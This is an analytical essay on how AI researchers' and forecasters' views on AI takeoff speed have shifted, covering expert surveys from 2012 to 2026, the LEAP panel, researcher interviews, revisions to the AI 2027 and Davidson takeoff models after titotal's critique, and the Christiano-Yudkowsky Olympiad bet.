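The scholars had a big advantage because they could run an experiment. Many got a clearer idea of when each theory held, and one team discovered that a decision in its own analysis had caused part of the conflict. Isch and colleagues heard only from people whose projects had led to a publication or were close to one, so the true success rate is probably lower. The AI forecasters had no experiment that could settle their dispute in eight weeks, and most of the cruxes they chose would not have an answer until 2030.

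## What repeated surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

Surveys of AI researchers reach many people who never joined the argument about takeoff. A third of the machine learning researchers who answered a 2016 survey had thought only a little, or very little, about when human-level AI would arrive, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Researchers answered the same takeoff questions in 2016, before Christiano and AI Impacts published their cases for gradual progress, and again in 2022 and 2023, after Yudkowsky's long reply. If those arguments had persuaded much of the field to expect a faster or slower takeoff, the later answers should differ from those given in 2016.

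### An early survey of four groups

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016; short version 2014), Müller and Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 how soon superintelligence would follow "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). They defined HLMI as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, respondents estimated the probability that AI which "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within 2 years and within 30. Müller and Bostrom interpreted the answers to mean that respondents gave a fast takeoff a low probability.

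| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

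The overall 30-year figure depends heavily on who replied. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 42% of the answers. Excluding them would have moved the median to between 50% and 60% without anyone changing their mind. The most-cited authors considered a fast takeoff half as likely as the whole sample did.

### The same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The surveys that AI Impacts helped to run are easier to compare with each other because they went to authors at leading machine learning conferences and their takeoff questions stayed almost the same. The 2016 survey had 352 responses. The 2022 survey had 738, some of them partial (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022), and the 2023 survey had 2,778 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Each person received only some of the questions,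 so far fewer people answered the ones about takeoff.

These surveys defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One question presented a short argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing nearly all research and development would speed up technological progress, including in AI, and this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents chose one of five ranges for the chance that the argument was "broadly correct".

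| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that technological progress will "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225 people) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| The same, within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Chance of AI "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
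| The same, within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
| How likely the short argument for an intelligence explosion is to be right | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Timelines: year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The only median takeoff estimate that changed was the chance of vastly superhuman AI within 30 years, which rose by 10 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. But a 30-year window is too long to distinguish a fast takeoff from a moderate one on Bostrom's scale. The two-year medians, which are more relevant to that distinction, stayed the same throughout.

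However, a median can stay the same while individual answers change, especially when people favor round numbers. In 2016, the middle half of answers on the chance of a dramatic speedup within two years ranged from 5% to 50%, so many people could have revised their answers without moving the median from 20%.

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' answers about the intelligence explosion argument became less extreme. The share who called it "quite likely", the highest category, fell from 12% to 7%, and the share who called it "quite unlikely", the lowest, fell from 25% to 20%. The share who called it "likely" rose from 17% to 26%. But the share giving the argument more than a 40% chance hardly changed, rising from 51% to 54%. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily move that share by up to about 8 points. The surveys are therefore good evidence against a large shift in opinion, but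 they could easily have missed the effect of arguments that persuaded one researcher in 20.

The questions are also poorly suited to the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagreed mainly about what would happen before machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people. The questions in the table cover what happens after that point, and none covers whether ability will jump. Someone might come to expect years of increasingly disruptive AI before HLMI, as Christiano does, and still give a 20% chance of a tenfold speedup in the two years after it. They might even lower their answer, because AI would already have made progress much faster before HLMI arrived.

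### Timelines moved while takeoff answers stayed still

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' forecast of the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of existing moved 13 years earlier, after shifting by only one year in the previous six. The 2023 survey followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely publicized open letters about AI safety. Researchers seem to have taken that year's events as evidence about when HLMI would arrive rather than about how fast progress would be afterwards. The surveys could separate the two because respondents answered the takeoff questions on the assumption that HLMI would exist.

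The new date may not reflect a real change of mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that researchers were following an old habit of putting AGI roughly 15 to 25 years in the future. The 2023 date fits that habit, at 24 years away. But the dates in the earlier surveys were 45 and 38 years away, so the habit can't by itself explain the sudden drop unless researchers adopted it after those surveys.

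A stronger reason for caution is that different people answered each survey, so the average could have moved because the makeup of the field had changed. In 2016, for example, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. If the two groups were equal in size, the simple average would be 52 years. If the Asian-educated group grew to two-thirds of the total, the average would fall to about 45 without anyone changing their forecast. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, although Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinions.

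A stable average can also hide changes in individual views. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of a new sample of researchers and of people who had answered in 2016. The new sample gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, close to the 2058 date that Zhang and colleagues calculated from the 2016 survey. But among the 49 people whose answers they could match across the two surveys, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. That change was not statistically significant, and it concerned timelines rather than takeoff speed.

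Zhang and colleagues also gave the new sample an easier milestone, in which machines needed to outperform people at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. An easier milestone should arrive sooner, so forecasts may have shifted later, as they did among the 49, even though the date barely changed.

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts set up a larger version of this comparison by contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and repeating questions they had seen before. The medians in the table don't come from matching each person's answers across surveys, so they can't show how many people changed their minds about takeoff.

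AI Impacts' more recent work on the series concerns existing data, with a reanalysis of the 2023 survey published in December 2024 and answers about its methods in October 2025. The latest published responses to the series' takeoff questions appear to be three years old.

### How wording moves the answers

One survey can produce very different forecasts for what seems to be the same event. In 2023, respondents overall gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance to machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Respondents may have imagined more physical work when they thought about occupations, or full automation may have seemed harder after they thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

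Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, some respondents gave the probability of HLMI by fixed dates, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Others gave the number of years until HLMI reached fixed probabilities, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. This gap is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. The shift still looks real, because even the longer 2023 forecast was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of about 37 years.

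The takeoff questions ask only for probabilities at fixed times, 2 and 30 years after HLMI. If the same effect applies to them, asking how many years takeoff would last would produce answers that implied a faster takeoff. The existing answers are more useful for detecting change between surveys than for measuring how long researchers expect takeoff to last.

The order of questions may also affect answers. In AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire, respondents estimated the chance of a tenfold speedup and of vastly superhuman AI before they saw the argument for an intelligence explosion, so reading it there could not have affected those estimates unless they went back and changed them. AI Impacts could easily have tested the argument's effect by showing it to a random half of respondents first, but did not.

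### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that surveys the same AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month, along with members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. An expert who considers a wide range of outcomes plausible can accept a good argument without changing their central forecast much.

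LEAP repeated one of its first questions in April and May 2026, nine months after people first answered it. The question was where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on the "Technological Richter Scale", devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

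The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, while the public's average changed by only 0.07. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

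Some individual forecasts changed more than these averages, in both directions. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. If those shares apply to the 264, about 40 people raised their forecasts by that much and 29 lowered them, a difference small enough to be chance. Some of these people may have learned something important, while others may have interpreted the scale differently or forgotten how they had approached the question nine months earlier. Asking a few panelists the same question twice within a week would show how much answers vary when little has changed.

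The scale does not measure takeoff, since someone might raise their forecast for 2040 because they expect AGI sooner, faster progress after AGI, or quicker adoption of AI by companies. The averages also don't show whether an argument or a new result caused the change.

An earlier wave, in November and December 2025, was more relevant to takeoff speed. The Forecasting Research Institute designed it around the idea that AI-driven improvements to AI could lead to an explosion of ability, as its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains. But many questions were about indirect signs, such as hiring, company valuations and data center capacity. On a test of difficult programming problems, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

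One reader thought this exaggerated the improvement, since GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems and earlier models had together solved three. Even so, panelists now had a reason to raise their forecasts that was independent of any essay. They got another during the spring survey. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

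LEAP has also had a problem with wording. Its first report said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what share of panelists would later say that a rapid scenario best matched the state of AI. A forecaster who was certain that progress would not be rapid could still answer 23% if they expected that many panelists to judge it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after criticism from readers, including a blogger called titotal, who discuss the mistake in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A later rise in this figure could mean that forecasters expected faster progress, or only that they expected more panelists to judge it rapid.

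The wave after the spring survey covered catastrophic risk, including the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a small pilot run with the institute, dealt with takeoff more directly. In it, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions. Repeating those questions with the LEAP panel would show whether individuals were revising their views on takeoff as well as on AI's overall importance.

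### What researchers say would change their minds

Interviews can provide the reasons behind researchers' views, which survey averages leave out. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

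Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical reasons for doubting that this would lead to explosive growth. Researchers mentioned limited computing power in 11 interviews and a shortage of good data in five. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and often expected deciding to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even scientists with decades of experience struggle to recognize the important ones in advance.

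Other participants expected the obstacles to be overcome. One company researcher described a threshold at which a model can judge and rank its own answers, after which human time would no longer limit progress. This resembles Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. Another company researcher rejected the "all or nothing view" and expected something "much more gradual", which is closer to Christiano's position. Both thought AI would contribute to its own development, but they disagreed about whether there would be an obvious moment when it took off.

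Researchers working at companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A former company researcher said people inside companies were confident because they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one worried about being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" for raising the subject. Skeptics noted that companies depend on investors and so have a financial reason to exaggerate.

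A professor from China reported that people on the social network Weibo did not think an intelligence explosion was possible. This is only one person's impression, but it contrasts with the surveys, in which researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI much sooner than others did. People can expect HLMI soon without expecting it to lead to an intelligence explosion.

Participants discussed milestones or evidence that would change their views in 22 of the interviews. Their answers included:

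- a model that writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake
- an AI that trains a modest language model almost entirely by itself, even if it can't do so reliably
- better judgment of research ideas in fields a model was not trained on
- more even ability across subjects, so that a weakness in one area no longer blocks self-improvement
- companies keeping their most advanced systems for internal use, which a forecasting researcher would take as a sign of fast takeoff

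Several people tracked the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. One company researcher assumed that this length would double every four months and that 40-hour tasks were perhaps five doublings away, which meant 20 months, or spring 2027. The researcher could therefore say roughly when their view should change if the trend broke.

None of the items on this list is an essay or an argument. But the interviewers often asked what "evidence or observations" would change researchers' minds, which invited them to name events, so the list doesn't show that arguments have no effect on them. Field and colleagues also asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a year, and how it compared with their own expectations. The answers could show who agreed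 with the scenario, but not whether reading it had changed their expectations.

The sample also favored people who already had views on the subject. Of 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to take part. Seven of them came from a search for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten came through personal connections or recommendations from other participants. Company participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the leading companies. If so, part of the difference between companies and universities comes from people changing jobs. Repeated surveys of company staff could then show growing belief in an intelligence explosion even if no individual had become more convinced.

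## How takeoff models change after criticism

Some AI researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted an intelligence explosion because computing power is limited. Without numbers, that doubt could imply a delay of two months or two decades. Some forecasters avoid this vagueness by writing their argument as a quantitative model. A critic can then change the value of an assumption they reject and calculate how far the forecast moves. If the modelers accept a criticism, they can publish the forecasts from before and after the change.

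### From training compute to software alone

Tom Davidson built an early model of this kind for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and explained it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). In the model, AI's ability rises continuously with "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. Each automated task adds to research effort, which makes software and chips more efficient. The resulting gain in effective compute lets AI automate more tasks.

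The model assumes continuous progress, so it can estimate how long a gradual takeoff would last but can't show whether Yudkowsky is right to expect a jump. Someone persuaded by his argument would reject that structural assumption, not just one of the model's numbers.

With Davidson's settings, the model put AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the same model with newer data gives median AGI dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. New data moved the date by about a decade while the argument stayed the same. The earlier date doesn't imply that Davidson's takeoff of about three years became any shorter.

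Davidson did not claim that this model handled the period after full automation well. Later work focuses on that period, especially on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that this could happen. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden) adds estimates of the initial speedup and of how far software is from its limits. Both papers draw heavily on the same earlier estimates of how research effort improves software, so they are not independent evidence.

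### A small dispute about *r*

Whether software progress can accelerate by itself depends largely on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, new research equal to all past research would make software four times as efficient. If good ideas become harder to find, *r* is lower.

Doubling software efficiency requires cumulative research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Suppose AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but AI works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The AI Futures Project uses the same formula. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

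| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1.0 | Same length | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 29 months | 148 months |

A small change in *r* can turn a software explosion into a slowdown. At an *r* of 1.2, even an endless series of doublings would take only 55 months in total, so software would reach whatever limits exist in less than five years. At 0.8, the tenth doubling alone would take more than two years, and by the end of it software would be about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start.

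Nobody can yet measure *r* precisely. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence, because empirical work so far has relied on flawed data and models. A critic who argues that *r* is 0.8 rather than 1.2 may not have found a mistake, since weak data can be compatible with both values. A forecaster who accepts this should become less certain about takeoff speed, but has no particular reason to switch from expecting a fast takeoff to expecting a slow one.

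### Limited computing power

The calculation above also assumes that adding AI researchers is enough to speed up research. Eth and Davidson consider two reasons why it might not be. First, training an AI system from scratch takes months. Second, improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power, so a company with a fixed number of chips might have a million AI researchers waiting to use them.

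Even a mild shortage of chips could stop progress from accelerating without changing *r*. Suppose *r* is 1.2, but each doubling of software efficiency speeds up useful research by 74% instead of 100%, because experiments have to wait for chips. Each doubling then takes about 2% longer than the last, and ten take 67 months instead of 38.

The shortage may be worse than that. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives an example in which a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%. If the same power law held for larger gains, making researchers ten times as productive would speed up progress about 2.2 times.

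Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could take less and less time as software improves. This is a good reply to the idea that a fixed number of chips allows only a fixed number of experiments. It works less well if researchers have to test their ideas on ever larger systems, because the savings would then go into bigger experiments. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project suggests that companies with vast amounts of AI labor could also get around the problem by switching to research that needs less computing power.

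The AI Futures Project has roughly estimated the effects of both obstacles. When it added computing power for experiments to its model in December 2025, its predicted date for fully automated coding was delayed by about a year. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues began to simulate the training runs that a company needs before it can benefit from a software improvement, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Eth and Davidson had discussed the same obstacle more than a year earlier, but the modelers say they made the change because of their own research on a policy plan.

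### *AI 2027* and its critic

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* are the best-documented case of a model that changed after criticism. The scenario came out in April 2025 with separate forecasts for timelines and takeoff. In the timelines forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when a leading company would develop a "superhuman coder". Each copy of this AI would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company could run 30 copies for every research engineer it has, using 5% of its computing power.

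The AI 2027 timelines forecast used two models to predict when AI would become a superhuman coder. One extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. The other estimated when AI would match the best humans on a set of research engineering problems, then added time for remaining difficulties such as working with very large codebases. Eli Lifland's medians from the two models were 2027 and 2028, but his overall forecast was 2030, partly because he thought the models might be missing something. Three forecasters from FutureSearch gave 2033.

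In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the timelines models and their code but not the takeoff forecast. Titotal mainly criticized a curve to which Lifland and Jurkovic had each given at least 40% probability. On this curve, task length first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time, so infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. AI could therefore handle tasks of any length within four years, however short the tasks it can do today. When a Reddit user changed the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

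Titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. Both fit the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other had reached only tasks that take a few months. This is a strong criticism because it shows that the forecasters had to use their own judgment to choose between the curves, since the data could not settle it.

Another objection concerned how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Titotal ran the model's formula backward to 2022 and found it implied a much larger speedup since then than the 3–30% Jurkovic had estimated. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant AI to make progress 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but a mistake in the code for this formula made it 3.06 times as fast. The mistake made the median date about nine months too early. The intended formula would have avoided the odd result for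 2022, because it approaches normal speed as one goes back in time and never falls below it.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He thanked titotal, offered a $500 reward for finding the mistakes, and agreed to withdraw one argument for the accelerating curve. He admitted that a graph the team had shared did not closely represent the model. But he stood by the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and defended using intuitive estimates where data don't exist. He first wrote that the critique was not strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly, but later edited the reply to say that the resulting changes plausibly would.

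The two sides also disagreed about whether a poorly tested model is worth publishing. Lifland thought the least bad model available deserved weight and gave critics something to improve. Titotal thought people should not base life decisions on it, and declined to offer an alternative. One reader had never relied on the technical models and had only given some weight to capable forecasters' intuitions. A bug in the code would give such a reader reason to trust the forecasters slightly less, but it wouldn't remove the main reason for the belief.

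### Errors, new data and judgment

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists dated forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland, often with reasons. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028, mainly because the argument behind the second *AI 2027* model had convinced him. Few forecasters have credited an argument so directly with changing their forecasts. But Kokotajlo added that the argument probably convinced him because events, such as a slowdown in the gains from early-stage training, had already shaped his intuitions.

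All the later revisions in this table concern timelines.

| Date | Forecast | Before | After | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lifland's task-length model, superhuman coder | 2027 | 2029 | Feedback on the model |
| May 2025 | Lifland's benchmark model, superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | Feedback on the model |
| July 2025 | Lifland's own view, AGI | 2031 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
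| November 2025 | Lifland's own view, AGI | 2033 | 2035 | Early results from a rebuilt model |
| December 2025 | Model with Lifland's median settings, superhuman coder | January 2027 | December 2031 | Mostly changes to the model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's own view, full coding automation | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | New data and changed judgment |
| April 2026 | Lifland's own view, full coding automation | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Mostly new data |

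Titotal's critique probably contributed to the July revision, but Lifland did not say how much of the two-year change came from the corrections. The May revision is harder to credit to titotal, who wrote most of the critique before seeing the updated model and published the critique afterwards.

The December revision is more informative because the AI Futures Project broke the five years down by cause. The project compared the new model with the original from April, so part of the five years comes from changes Lifland had already made in May.

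| Change to the model | Approximate delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth than expected in the length of tasks AI can do | 0.6 years | New data |
| Other changes to settings | 0.4 years | Mostly judgment |
| Smaller speedup from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years | Errors and a modeling choice |
| Slower future growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | Judgment |
| Computing power for experiments | 1 year | A missing factor |

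The two-year item includes the mistake in the speedup formula and a more basic one. The original model assumed, without the forecasters realizing it, that gains in software efficiency never became harder to find, so AI that doubled research speed would double the rate of progress forever. About half of the remaining difference in the speedup came from the faulty formula, and the rest from a less optimistic way of filling in the values between the present and full automation. Errors therefore explain up to two of the five years, and new data explain only about seven months. The AI Futures Project concluded that better modeling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

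The rebuilt model still makes the assumption titotal criticized most, that each doubling in task length takes less time than the last. When Kokotajlo assumed steady doublings instead and left his other settings alone, his forecast for full coding automation moved five years later, to 2034. But steady doublings every four months, the pace of recent models, would bring the date back to 2030, so new data could cancel most of that delay.

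In April 2026, after seeing results from new models, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). Kokotajlo also decided that AI would need to handle tasks of only one year, not three, to automate coding. This removes about 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or a little over six months at his new pace. He made this change because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so it was also a response to a new result. The announcement lists no such change for Lifland, whose forecast date moved by a similar amount, which suggests that the measured trend accounts for most of the shift.

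Critics and the modelers had both noticed that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full coding automation. In response, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update added two other ways to estimate the date of full automation, one from company revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which he considered roughly a lower bound, the wait would be 44 months.

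All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the settings for each method, and they acknowledged that they might have favored values that confirmed their existing views. By then the more conservative FutureSearch had also begun to revise its forecasts, because many of the scenario's predictions seemed to it to be close to what AI companies and the US government were doing (FutureSearch, 2026).

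### The takeoff forecast

The takeoff forecast in *AI 2027* used values of *r* between 1.56 and 2.77, so each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the last. In the December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project replaced *r* with estimates of "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. The model's outcome now depends on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

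With the new model's median settings, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if research taste were the only thing improving. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 19 months under the old assumption and 13 years under the new one. The actual forecasts differ much less, because the new model also includes growth in computing power and further automation of coding. The new model still gave a 38% chance that the takeoff from superhuman coder to superintelligence would be at least as fast as the old median.

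This change came mainly from a new way of thinking about the problem, unlike most later changes to the timelines. The modelers used historical data on how quickly AI had passed through the human range in various tasks, but no recent AI result had shown that takeoff would be slower. Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff in the following year, and thought that disputes about how to model it mattered more at this stage than evidence about particular settings. He also trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

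Lifland also adjusted the model's estimates. He raised the chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of full coding automation from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model left out the automation of chip production and the rest of the economy. He raised the chance of a takeoff in less than a year only from 26% to 30%, since new factories take time to build.

Changes since then have been smaller. The April 2026 revision moved the dates for full coding automation and for AI that matches top experts in nearly everything by about 1.5 years each, so the forecast length of takeoff hardly changed. In August, adding training runs slowed the forecast takeoff, while early results from an evaluation of research taste led Lifland to adjust two settings toward a faster one. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, gave a 25% chance that some unknown obstacle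 would prevent a takeoff shorter than six months.

Using the same model has not led the forecasters to agree. Readers pointed out in August that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for AI that matches top experts were no closer than before, even though they work together, see the same data and use the same equations. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The two forecasters put different values into the model and adjust its results differently, so they can say exactly where they disagree, but that gives neither of them a reason to change his forecast.

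### A joint statement with "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* was published, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will affect the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. In a later guide on their newsletter of the same name, they discussed why a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027* is hard to find, and how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

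The two sides nevertheless published a joint statement that November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025). Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, through continuous progress that accelerates rapidly once AI automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan expected ordinary year-on-year economic growth. The two sides disagreed about how fast continuous progress would become, since neither predicted the kind of jump that Yudkowsky expects.

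Kapoor and colleagues agreed in the statement that AI's economic impact would be comparable to the internet's, and that AI might still fail at routine tasks at the end of the decade. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems by itself. They supported transparency from developers, independent audits and governments that can track what AI companies are doing. On takeoff, they agreed that recursive self-improvement should not happen unmonitored. People can support that precaution whether they think an intelligence explosion is likely or only possible.

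There is no sign that the statement changed a forecast. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2033 to 2035 that month, but he attributed the change to early results from the new model. Kokotajlo's date was then around 2030, and he explained that events were running somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. In the statement, Kapoor and Narayanan said they expected gradual growth but gave no median date, so a small change in their views would be hard to detect.

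## How bets and new AI results change forecasts

People who can't persuade each other can still look for an event to which they assign different probabilities, then wait to see whether it happens. Christiano and Yudkowsky tried this in their 2021 conversation but struggled to find one. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, people holding either view would expect much the same events until the sudden catastrophe that Yudkowsky expected.

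Yudkowsky named several events that looked more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and companies spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers either, and thought the $10 trillion model would come only after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI. Christiano was happy to bet on fast economic growth before the end of the world, but if Yudkowsky had won, he would have been paid just before the catastrophe he predicted, with little time to use the money.

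### The Olympiad bet

They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which top school students from around the world have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In November 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky said his probability was at least 16%.

Christiano first thought such a result was significantly more than five years away and gave it less than 4%. He raised his forecast to 8% after spending a few hours looking up old problems and medal thresholds, though no new AI result had come out that week. Yudkowsky's forecast was still twice as high.

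In February 2022, Christiano published the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest earned gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. They staked credibility rather than money.

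Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. Someone who considered their models equally likely to be right beforehand should give Yudkowsky's a 67% probability after an AI wins gold. If no AI won gold, the same person should give Christiano's only 52%, because the two forecasts gave that outcome similar probabilities (92% and 84%).

That calculation, though, compares two forecasters, neither of whom had studied the question for long. One commenter proposed multiplying Yudkowsky's odds by 1.05 instead of 2, and Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice to others. For someone who gives a sudden takeoff a 30% chance, multiplying the odds by 1.05 raises that chance to 31%, and doubling them raises it to 46%.

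Christiano planned a slightly larger change to his own forecasts. If an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a "hard" takeoff from 30% to 50%, because the result would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the slow scaling-up of machine learning does. He might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Few forecasters have written down in advance how a result would change both their takeoff and timeline forecasts.

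His numbers also suggest that he saw only a weak link between the contest and takeoff. Combined with his 8% forecast for gold, they imply that he gave gold about a 13% chance if takeoff would be hard and a 6% chance if it wouldn't. Without a gold medal, his probability of a hard takeoff should have fallen only to about 28%.

He gave several reasons why the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous. There was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. Companies had invested little in theorem proving, which had little economic value, so it wasn't the kind of crowded field where he expects jumps to be rare. He thought other questions would have tested those claims, but he and Yudkowsky had found none on which they disagreed.

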